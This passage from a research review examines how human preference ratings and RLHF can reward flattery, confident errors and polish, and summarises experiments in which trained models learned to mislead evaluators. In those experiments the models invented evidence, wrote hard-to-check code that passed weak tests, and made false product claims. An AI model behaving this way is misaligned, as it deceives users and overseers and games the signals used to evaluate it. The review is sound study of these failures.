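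The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and much more than making false statements or misrepresenting material in the request. Training a system on these scores would therefore reward attempting every request more than getting facts right. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the study couldn't establish whether raters cared about them.

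As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different request. Raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as containing more false statements, even though pairing an answer with the wrong request doesn't change whether its statements are true. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression affected the more specific judgments.

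In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write more assertively or more cautiously. The three authors checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the real error rates. The paid raters caught fewer false statements than the authors did, and missed more when the writing was assertive. The authors found fewer false statements than usual in the cautious texts, partly because these texts were shorter and contained fewer claims, but the paid raters reported more than usual.

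Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but this is weaker evidence of bias because the assertive answers may have been better. The comparison with the authors' own checks doesn't have that problem, although the authors knew what they were testing and may have made mistakes too.

### What people prefer and what reward models exaggerate

In ordinary preference data, an answer's features usually occur together. An answer with a list tends to be longer, and an answer full of technical terms may come from a model that knows more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness separately. They had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of one feature, then rewrite the result to contain less of it, and compared the two rewrites.

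For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority judgment. Participants recruited through Prolific in the US and UK judged four of the features. Three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves, because the questions required knowledge of language technology. The researchers also scored the pairs with four reward models.

People mostly disliked padding and jargon. They chose the longer version 34% of the time and the version with more jargon 21% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% for the reward models. Both people and the reward models chose the version structured as a list in about 90% of pairs. People chose the flattering version roughly half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, but three commercial language models acting as judges chose it in 75% to 85% of pairs.

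Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the exaggeration in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54% of the time. These raters may still have disliked jargon, if it often appeared in answers that were better for other reasons. A reward model is trained on the choices without the reasons for them, so it may learn to favor the jargon itself. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. A bias in a trained model is therefore poor evidence that its raters had the same bias.

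Some of the preference for lists came from people. When only one of the answers being compared in the training data had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. But this doesn't establish whether the lists made the answers easier to use or only made them look organized.

Expert raters respond to presentation too. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed two datasets of comparisons between answers to scientific questions. One had 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and the other had 169 by 31 annotators who had or were studying for PhDs. All the raters could look up the cited sources.

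The study distinguished the number of citations from their diversity. Four citations to four different papers are more diverse than four citations with three to the same paper. After accounting for length and content, it found that people preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. In the larger dataset, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a 1.8-point rise in an answer's chance of winning, and an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point fall. In the smaller dataset, the effects were +11.7 and −6.5 points. Annotators in the smaller dataset also penalized answers by 10.1 points when the citations didn't match the reference list, while four language models acting as judges showed no comparable penalty.

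Length had no clear effect in the larger dataset, but in the smaller one longer answers had a 21-point advantage. The smaller dataset compares only two models, so the advantage may come from some other difference between the model that wrote longer answers and the one that wrote shorter ones. Hou and colleagues stress that all these results are correlations.

### Evidence that raters reward substance

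The largest of these studies gives a more favorable picture of raters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation run by Prolific in which people in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice. Each message goes to both models. After at least three messages, the participant compares the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety, then picks an overall winner or a tie.

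Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 clear wins, 23,707 people and 51 models, in data up to June 2026. A language model scored the conversations for features such as flattery and how far each answer achieved the user's goal. For every win by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering, there were 2.49 wins by a more effective answer that didn't rely on length or flattery.

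Prolific also estimated how much each feature changed an answer's odds of winning. The percentages below, converted from its odds ratios, are the chance that an answer wins when it is one standard deviation ahead of the other on that feature and the two are otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | All votes pooled | Accounting for each model's overall strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 (60%) | 1.28 (56%) |
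| Flattery | 1.33 (57%) | 1.12 (53%) |
| Length | 0.94 (48%) | 0.96 (49%) |

In the pooled votes, flattery appears to raise the odds of winning by 33% instead of 12%. Pooling can inflate the effect if stronger models also flatter more, because wins that may be due to their capability then look like the result of flattery. A reward model trained on the pooled votes doesn't take the answering model's identity as an input, so it can learn the inflated effect.

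Prolific instead attributes the inflation in the pooled figure to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But weak models lose more often, so their flattery would seem to lower the figure. The cause of the inflation is therefore unclear. A small reward for flattery remains after the adjustment.

The 2.49-to-1 ratio also calls for caution because it leaves out wins in which the better answer was also more flattering. It relies on a language model's judgment of which answer was more effective, which nobody checked against what the answers did for users. If polish sways the model for the same reasons it sways people, the ratio will count polish as substance. Prolific's results agree with Hosking and colleagues on one weakness of raters, since answers that expressed an appropriate level of confidence won slightly less often than overconfident ones.

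Both results can be true, because people can prefer effective answers in most comparisons and still miss a confident error. Raters may also do better when they choose the subject and ask follow-up questions, as in HUMAINE, than when they assess a summary of an article they didn't pick.

### Raters' backgrounds and values

Prolific sorted the HUMAINE votes by how each person reached a decision. In about 42% of votes, the person preferred the winner on nearly everything. In 41%, some of the four qualities decided the result and the others were tied. In the remaining 17%, the person picked a winner despite preferring the other model on at least one quality. People repeated their own pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained about 1% of the variation in how people judged.

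*Beyond Demographics* (2025) found a similar result for other subjective judgments about text. Models that learned from an annotator's past labels usually predicted that person's judgments better than models given only the person's social and demographic characteristics.

Yet groups of raters can rank models differently. In the earlier HUMAINE data, covering 28 models, Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. Between the same age groups in the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

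Both results can be true. Suppose two age groups of equal size compare models A and B, and older people choose A 55% of the time while younger people choose it 45% of the time. Age then explains only 1% of the variation in individual votes, and guessing each vote from the voter's age would be right only 55% of the time. But A wins by ten points among older people and loses by ten among younger people, a difference that is easy to detect with thousands of votes. Many models in the middle of a ranking are nearly tied, so even smaller differences can reorder them.

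The subject of the conversation matters too. About 72% of the HUMAINE conversations in the earlier data were requests for information, and people of different backgrounds may want much the same thing from those. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought harder subjects for PRISM, the public dataset of ratings from 1 to 100 described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and values, and asked for some conversations about their values and some about controversies in their community. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations involving 21 models.

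Model rankings depended on who was rating and what they discussed. One model dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and another gained seven among participants from Africa. Some of this variation could have come from people asking different questions, but people who asked the same question also disagreed about the answers, as with the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

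Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels made up only of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the US sample, people would choose even the most popular model first only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others picked at random.

A preference dataset can also miss differences between raters when the answers they choose from are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the chatbot writes four secular answers, the labels can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

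Researchers asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers edited to be more traditional or more secular, and to put more weight on security or on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four ordinary model answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time, compared with 60% when researchers asked a model to write four answers with diverse values. Weak links between raters' backgrounds and their preferences in ordinary data may therefore partly reflect how little the answers differ.

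### How often raters agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures rater agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It covers two datasets, MultiPref, which has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000.

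| Source | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Which answer is better, MultiPref | Kappa 0.27 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Which answer is better, HelpSteer2 | Kappa 0.39 |
| Hosking and colleagues | Whether a text contains a false statement | 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which also adjusts for chance |
| Hosking and colleagues | Whether a text refuses the request | 0.94 on Gwet's AC1 |
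| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Longer or shorter version | 71.9% |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Vaguer or more specific version | 85.7% |

The percentages in the last two rows make agreement look stronger than it was. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave a unanimous pair a score of 1 and a two-to-one split a score of 2/3, and left out pairs without a majority, so the lowest possible result is 67%. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, and three people picking at random among the two answers and a tie would average about 71%. Agreement on length was close to chance, and so was agreement on flattery, at 74.1%. On these two features, some of the conflict between reward models and the human majority probably comes from majorities that could change with different raters.

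People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 79%.

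Self-agreement limits how well anyone can predict people's choices, but the same rate of self-agreement can imply different limits. If people pick their usual favorite 80% of the time in every pair, they will agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the best possible predictor will be right 80% of the time. If they instead always make the same choice in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the rest, they will also agree with themselves 68% of the time, but the best possible predictor will be right only 68% of the time.

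Prolific's best attempts to predict HUMAINE votes reached about 66% accuracy. If HUMAINE participants changed their answers as often as those ten people did, better methods could add 2 to 14 percentage points. Prolific has not yet asked its participants to repeat their comparisons, so it doesn't know how many of the votes it failed to predict reflect stable taste.

### When disagreement is an error

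Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after setting aside pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. They then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded likely causes, with more than one allowed per pair. Length was the most common cause, recorded for 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was recorded for 20% and 32%, unclear requests for 20% and 22%, and factual mistakes or other faults in the answers for 14% and 24%.

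These figures reflect the researchers' interpretations, since they didn't ask the raters for their reasons. Three of the researchers classified the same pairs separately and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. A rater who preferred a short answer may have done so because it was short or because the long one contained a mistake.

Raters can disagree because they have different preferences or because one of them made an error. In one example, a person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. A reader with plenty of time and a reader in a hurry can disagree about which is better without either being wrong. In another example, a person asked for an algorithm to solve a problem in number theory, and one answer offered the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and doesn't solve that problem. A rater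 who preferred this answer because it seemed correct made an error.

Other cases combine facts and values. One user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and raters compared an answer that rejected the idea with one that offered methods. They might disagree about whether physical punishment works, which evidence could settle, or about whether it would be acceptable even if it did. Showing them the evidence and asking again would help to distinguish the two, because a disagreement that persists is more likely to be about values.

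Developers often treat all disagreement among raters as noise and keep only the majority's choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on such labels scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed. Even agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, since raters can share a mistake.

### Could working conditions change the labels?

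A rater's judgment might also change during the work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained psychological strain could lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis and that they have no direct evidence from preference raters. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers look at violent or abusive material.

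If strained raters produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, labels that would otherwise split evenly between two answers will split 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting one. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this 3-point shift.

Ratings from people with the same employer and schedule may also shift together. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

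The hypothesis predicts that raters will prefer unconditional approval more as they see more distressing material, and that the effect on trained models will be strongest when users describe loss, loneliness or a crisis. The hypothesis becomes less likely if labels stay stable over time after researchers account for changes in the subject, the models and the instructions. Testing the first prediction requires records that AI companies and their contractors hold. A company could also test it directly by giving raters the same pairs of responses at the start and end of a shift, with the order randomized.

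Some evidence from a different task suggests that labeling habits can change. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches in which two of the annotators produced more long runs. Fatigue might explain this, but the study involves only three people, and careless repetition isn't the same as a growing preference for comforting answers.

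### Tastes and mistakes

Collecting more labels doesn't separate what raters value from what they get wrong. For example, the scientists' preference for fewer citations could be explained in two ways, and the labels fit both. The scientists may have found long strings of references hard to read, in which case a developer should probably cut them. Or they may have avoided answers that would take longer to check, in which case cutting references would make errors harder to catch.

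Controlled rewriting can show that adding a list caused people to choose an answer, but not whether the list helped them. Demographic records can show that two groups want different things, but not whether one group is misinformed. Asking the same people twice can't separate taste from error either, because someone can make the same mistake both times.

Hosking and colleagues could identify some of the raters' mistakes because they checked the facts separately from the ratings. The same method is harder to apply to flattery. A person who prefers a chatbot's praise for an essay may enjoy the encouragement while knowing the essay is weak, or may believe the praise and submit the essay unchanged. The label is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher would need an independent assessment of the essay and some way to find out what the writer believed.

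## Experiments that check human ratings against known answers

When tasks have known answers, researchers can count how often people approve of wrong ones. The most informative experiments compare these counts for an AI system before and after training, or for two systems that learned from different signals.

### Approval and correctness after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested two small language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. The other model wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

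For the reading task, 35 evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which version of the model had produced each output.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, with a reward model trained on Arena votes and with one trained on people's judgments of arguments in a similar reading task. They had too few human labels for programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward was meant to imitate students in a pilot study, who had relied on a few simple tests (2.4 per program on average). It correlated with the evaluators' judgments (0.59) almost as well as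 those judgments correlated with one another (0.63).

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

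Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there can't come from better answers. In the second row, the evaluators' final error rate was higher than if they had flipped a coin.

The evaluators don't seem to have put in less effort when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both the original and trained models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the trained reading model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for one answer, while the original sometimes switched to the other answer partway through. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed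 all of them. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clearer structure made the error easier to find.

The programming reward was an outcome label because software ran the tests and no person rated the programs during training. The programming result therefore shows what can happen when an outcome label misses the same errors as the people who check the work.

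Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness and had evaluators judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, more than the training procedure, caused the models to mislead people. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, so a developer who looked only at approval would have missed most of the improvement.

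### A problem with the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reran part of the reading experiment and found a serious problem in its code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the code cut them to fit a limit of 482 tokens during training. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument with only the question and the two possible answers as context, without any of the passage.

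Under these conditions, the reading model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it. The critics' copy of the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Making the argument sound better was one of the few ways left to raise the reward.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step before answering. With the reward model based on Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage.

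In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers argue that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that hiding the passage imitates a person who has no time to check a long text. But the evaluators in the original study had the passage, and someone with three minutes can still search it for a quotation. The reward model did not have the passage to check against, so it was a much weaker judge than the people it represented.

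The critique doesn't change the human results. People with the passage in front of them did approve more wrong answers after training. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model, at least for reading questions. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that about 30% of the programming problems exceeded the input length limit, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

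### Ratings before and after the purchase

In their television shop experiment, Liang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two chatbots from the same language model and changing only the timing of the feedback. One chatbot learned from immediate feedback at the end of the chat, and the other from hindsight feedback.

The researchers then recruited 200 people in the US through Prolific and used ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people talked to one chatbot and ten to the other. Participants received a requirement and chose questions from a menu. The researchers had generated the chatbot's answers in advance. Everyone gave an immediate rating after deciding and a hindsight rating later, and buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

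| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

True utility is the purchase score, which is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable product. The average would be −0.16 if, out of 100 customers, 50 bought an unsuitable product, 16 bought nothing and 34 bought the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate is based on buyers' decisions to return their purchases.

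The immediate ratings did not show which chatbot was worse. They differed by 0.05, which is well within the range expected by chance with 100 people per chatbot. If a difference of that size were real, detecting it reliably would take about 6,000 people per chatbot, and the result would favor the worse chatbot. By contrast, the difference in true utility was more than five times its standard error.

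Immediate ratings also correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback (p = 0.0005), but the study found no significant correlation for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). So the same question, put to similar people, may be informative about one chatbot and nearly useless for another that has learned to influence the answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because Liang and colleagues tested whether each correlation differed from zero but didn't test whether the two differed from each other.

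Real people supplied the ratings in the table, but a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the feedback used for training. It played the customer and compared conversations from two shops, producing 10,000 comparisons for each type of setting. To check the model's judgments, the researchers asked 30 people to make the same comparison in each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging but are also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. The experiment is strong evidence that people can't see the harm in time, and somewhat weaker evidence that their own labels would have trained the same chatbot.

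Simulated customers gave high ratings even more readily. In a version with an older language model, they gave mostly 5s to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, while its average purchase score fell to −0.71. The effect also extended beyond shopping. On a test of recognizing false answers to questions, which neither training run used, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback but was 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

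Training with hindsight feedback didn't fix every fault. A customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks asked a hindsight-trained chatbot about three products. It recommended one at $950 as the only suitable option and didn't mention a suitable one at $770. The customer bought the more expensive machine, which scores 0.81. Someone who learns only that the racks are adjustable has no reason to complain, so this feedback can't train the chatbot to mention the cheaper machine.

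The participants spent imaginary money on requirements that someone else had given them. A real buyer might check the specifications elsewhere before spending $1,000, which would limit the damage. On the other hand, the participants learned the full truth from the shop immediately, which rarely happens with real purchases.

### Using votes to predict votes

Frick and colleagues studied which test of a reward model best predicts the quality of the language model trained with it. They had nine reward models each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and another answer became the "rejected" one. They trained nine copies of the same language model, one on each reward model's pairs. They then put the copies on Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes, including votes on three models without this training.

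The best of the nine scored 1216 and the worst 1172, compared with 1178 for the language model before this training. On Arena's scale, the best one's 38-point lead over the original model means winning about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine scored below the original model, but by less than the margin of error.

The best predictor of these scores was how often a reward model had agreed with people about individual pairs in earlier Arena votes. Agreement with correctness checks predicted them less well, and mathematics was the most useful subject among those checks. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and later popularity. With nine models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the advantage of preference labels over correctness checks is uncertain. The researchers also compared many measures, which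 makes it more likely that one would do well by chance.

This is evidence that preference labels are valid predictors of popularity on Arena. The new votes concerned new answers, from models that didn't exist when the earlier votes were cast. The prediction could have failed, as it did for RewardBench, an established benchmark on which higher-scoring reward models tended to produce less popular language models.

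The reasoning is circular if the goal is to find out whether the models help people. The earlier and later votes came from the same website, as did 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts. If the site's visitors tend to vote for confident but wrong answers, a reward model with the same tendency will agree with the earlier votes, and a language model trained with it will win the later ones. The correlation would then be high whether or not the models helped people.

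Given pairs of short programs, one correct and one incorrect, the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the correct program only 44% of the time. Yet the language model trained with it ranked third of the nine on Arena. A language model can therefore rank high on Arena even if its reward model is poor at recognizing working programs. This doesn't prove that voters ignored bad code, because Arena covers many other subjects and the same reward model did well on mathematics (73%).

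Frick and colleagues also adjusted the Arena scores for the style of the answers. The preference measures then predicted the scores slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before. This fits the idea that the two sets of votes agreed partly because voters in both sets favored certain styles. To avoid checking votes against other votes, researchers would need to judge the trained models by something else, such as whether users solved the problem they had asked about.

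### Comparisons that recover accuracy

The most favorable result for comparisons comes from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026). Remeli and Hardt ranked between 10 and 27 language models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, covering mathematics, science, reasoning and general knowledge. They ranked the models once by accuracy and once using only comparisons between pairs of answers, which were made by a judge that never saw the correct answer and combined with the Bradley-Terry formula.

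On four of the five benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9 (1 means identical rankings). Only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in a different order in the two rankings. Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's possible preference for models from its own developer changed these results little.

All the judges were language models, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about human raters. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI, and the researchers also tried four others. They asked each judge which answer it was more confident was correct, not which one it liked, so the experiment doesn't test satisfaction either.

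The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions, only 4.9% of which the main judge could answer itself. The judge put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order when it compared answers, and 38% when it marked each answer as right or wrong. Two other weak judges, from Microsoft and Google, put about 42% and 38% of pairs in the wrong order using comparisons, while a random ranking would average 50%. A stronger judge, OpenAI's o3, got about 9% wrong. Comparisons can therefore rank models more accurately than direct marking when the judge is weak, but not reliably.

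In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some other basis. Rankings built from these pairs alone still matched the ranking by accuracy fairly well, with 16% of model pairs out of order. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this agreement to echo, their term for a model repeating itself after giving its answer. Less accurate models did this more often, so a judge who disliked repetition would tend to favor the more accurate model even when both answers were right.

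To test whether echo caused the judge's choices, the researchers added repeated text to answers that had none. When both answers were correct or both were wrong, the first answer's chance of winning fell from 65% to 29% if they added the repetition to it, and rose to 81% if they added it to the other. When only one answer was correct, the repetition made no clear difference. The judge was o3, and a weaker judge might be easier to distract.

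### Measuring with a signal and training on it

The results seem to conflict. Weak judges' comparisons ranked models nearly correctly, but in the other experiments people approved of wrong answers and were satisfied with bad purchases. One explanation is that a judge's mistakes average out when models are ranked over many items, whereas a model trained on the judge's ratings learns to produce the kinds of outputs the judge wrongly favors.

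The first half of this explanation holds only for some kinds of mistake. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%, and whether one is right doesn't depend on whether the other is. In 28% of comparisons only A is right, in 18% only B is right, and in 54% they are both right or both wrong. A mediocre judge picks the right answer 70% of the time when there is one to pick, and otherwise chooses at random. A then wins

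0.28 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 52%

of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the judge would put the models in the wrong order about a third of the time. With 10,000, it almost never would.

Now suppose that B writes more neatly, so the judge picks B in 60% of the comparisons where correctness favors neither model. A's share falls to 46.6%, and 10,000 comparisons will almost always put B first. More comparisons don't remove this bias. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) similarly warns that if an analysis combines judges but ignores the differences between them, more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong".

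So averaging can't fully explain why the rankings in *Correct Looks Better* were accurate. The judge's preferences favored some models over others, but mostly the more accurate ones. This pattern depended on which models were compared. A developer could raise a weak model's ranking by training it to stop repeating itself, even if it answered no more questions correctly.

The second half of the explanation can be worked out in a similar way. Suppose that the score of an answer is its quality plus the rater's error, and that a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as Frick and colleagues did to choose the preferred answers. If quality and error follow bell curves, with standard deviations q and e and a correlation of c between them, the fraction of the gain in score that is a real gain in quality is

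(q² + cqe) / (q² + e² + 2cqe)

Here are three cases. The gains are relative to an average answer.

| q | e | c | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.75 | 2.50 | −0.62 |

In the first case, the rater's error is as large as the differences in quality, and selection still improves the answers, though by only half as much as the scores suggest. In the second, the answers hardly differ in quality, so selection mostly picks those the rater overestimates. The reading experiment with shortened passages was close to the second case, because the model could do little to become more accurate and could raise its reward mainly by arguing more persuasively. With full passages, accuracy had much more room to improve, and the same kind of reward model raised it by 23 points.

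In the third case, the things that raise the score also lower the quality, so selecting for a high score makes the answers worse than average. In the shop, for example, falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution pleases the customer and causes the bad purchase. This explains why training pushed the purchase score below zero in the shop but left correctness roughly unchanged in the study by Wen and colleagues.

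Training repeats this kind of selection many times and can also change the range of answers the model produces, so the errors can be larger than in the table. Liang and colleagues found some evidence of this. With immediate feedback, the final purchase score was −0.71 for a method that scored new answers from the chatbot during training, compared with −0.51 for a method that used only a fixed set of comparisons.

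Frick and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a signal needs different qualities for measuring models than for training them. They had each reward model rank 20 existing language models and compared its ranking with the one from human votes. The agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the later popularity of the language model trained with that reward model. A reward model can rank existing models well because its mistakes about individual answers cancel out, but the language model learns from those individual scores during training. Reward models' scores in their weakest subject areas also predicted later popularity better than their average scores did. The researchers suggest that a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

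The explanation therefore still holds, with two changes. First, a ranking is reliable only if the rating errors don't favor the worse model, which a large sample doesn't guarantee. Second, training on a flawed signal doesn't always make a system worse. The result depends on how much real improvement is available and whether the rater's errors reward something harmful.

The experiments differ in more than training, so its effect can't be fully isolated. Remeli and Hardt used language models to judge correctness on short factual or mathematical problems, while Liang and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with advice about products they couldn't inspect. Either the judge or the question could explain some of the conflict between their results. Several of the ranked models, including GPT-4o, had also gone through RLHF before the comparison, so ordinary preference training didn't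 spoil the rankings on these benchmarks.

A direct test would be to train a model to win the approval of the judge in *Correct Looks Better*, add it to that paper's comparison, and see whether its rank rose more than its accuracy. Remeli and Hardt leave this for future work. The programming experiment comes closest so far. Ten people judged a model's programs for the same 250 problems before and after it was trained on a signal that resembled their own judgments. Even averaged over all 250 problems, their judgments made the trained model look 14 points better, although its programs were barely more correct.

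## How users rate AI advice and what the advice does to them

Researchers can compare how people rate a chatbot's advice with how it affects their beliefs, intentions and choices. They can do this even when nobody can look up the right answer afterwards, as when someone asks whether to apologize to a sister after a quarrel. Judging whether an effect is an improvement takes another standard, such as a correct answer to part of the task or the opinion of people outside the quarrel.

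### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 language models 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the writer's behavior in 51% of the forum posts and the harmful action in 47% of the statements. The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to be an average gap in percentage points, since the forum endorsed none of the posts and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

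The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. They didn't know the forum's verdict. They wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

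The table gives the effect of sycophantic advice compared with disapproving advice. Participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends.

| Change in average rating | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
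| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

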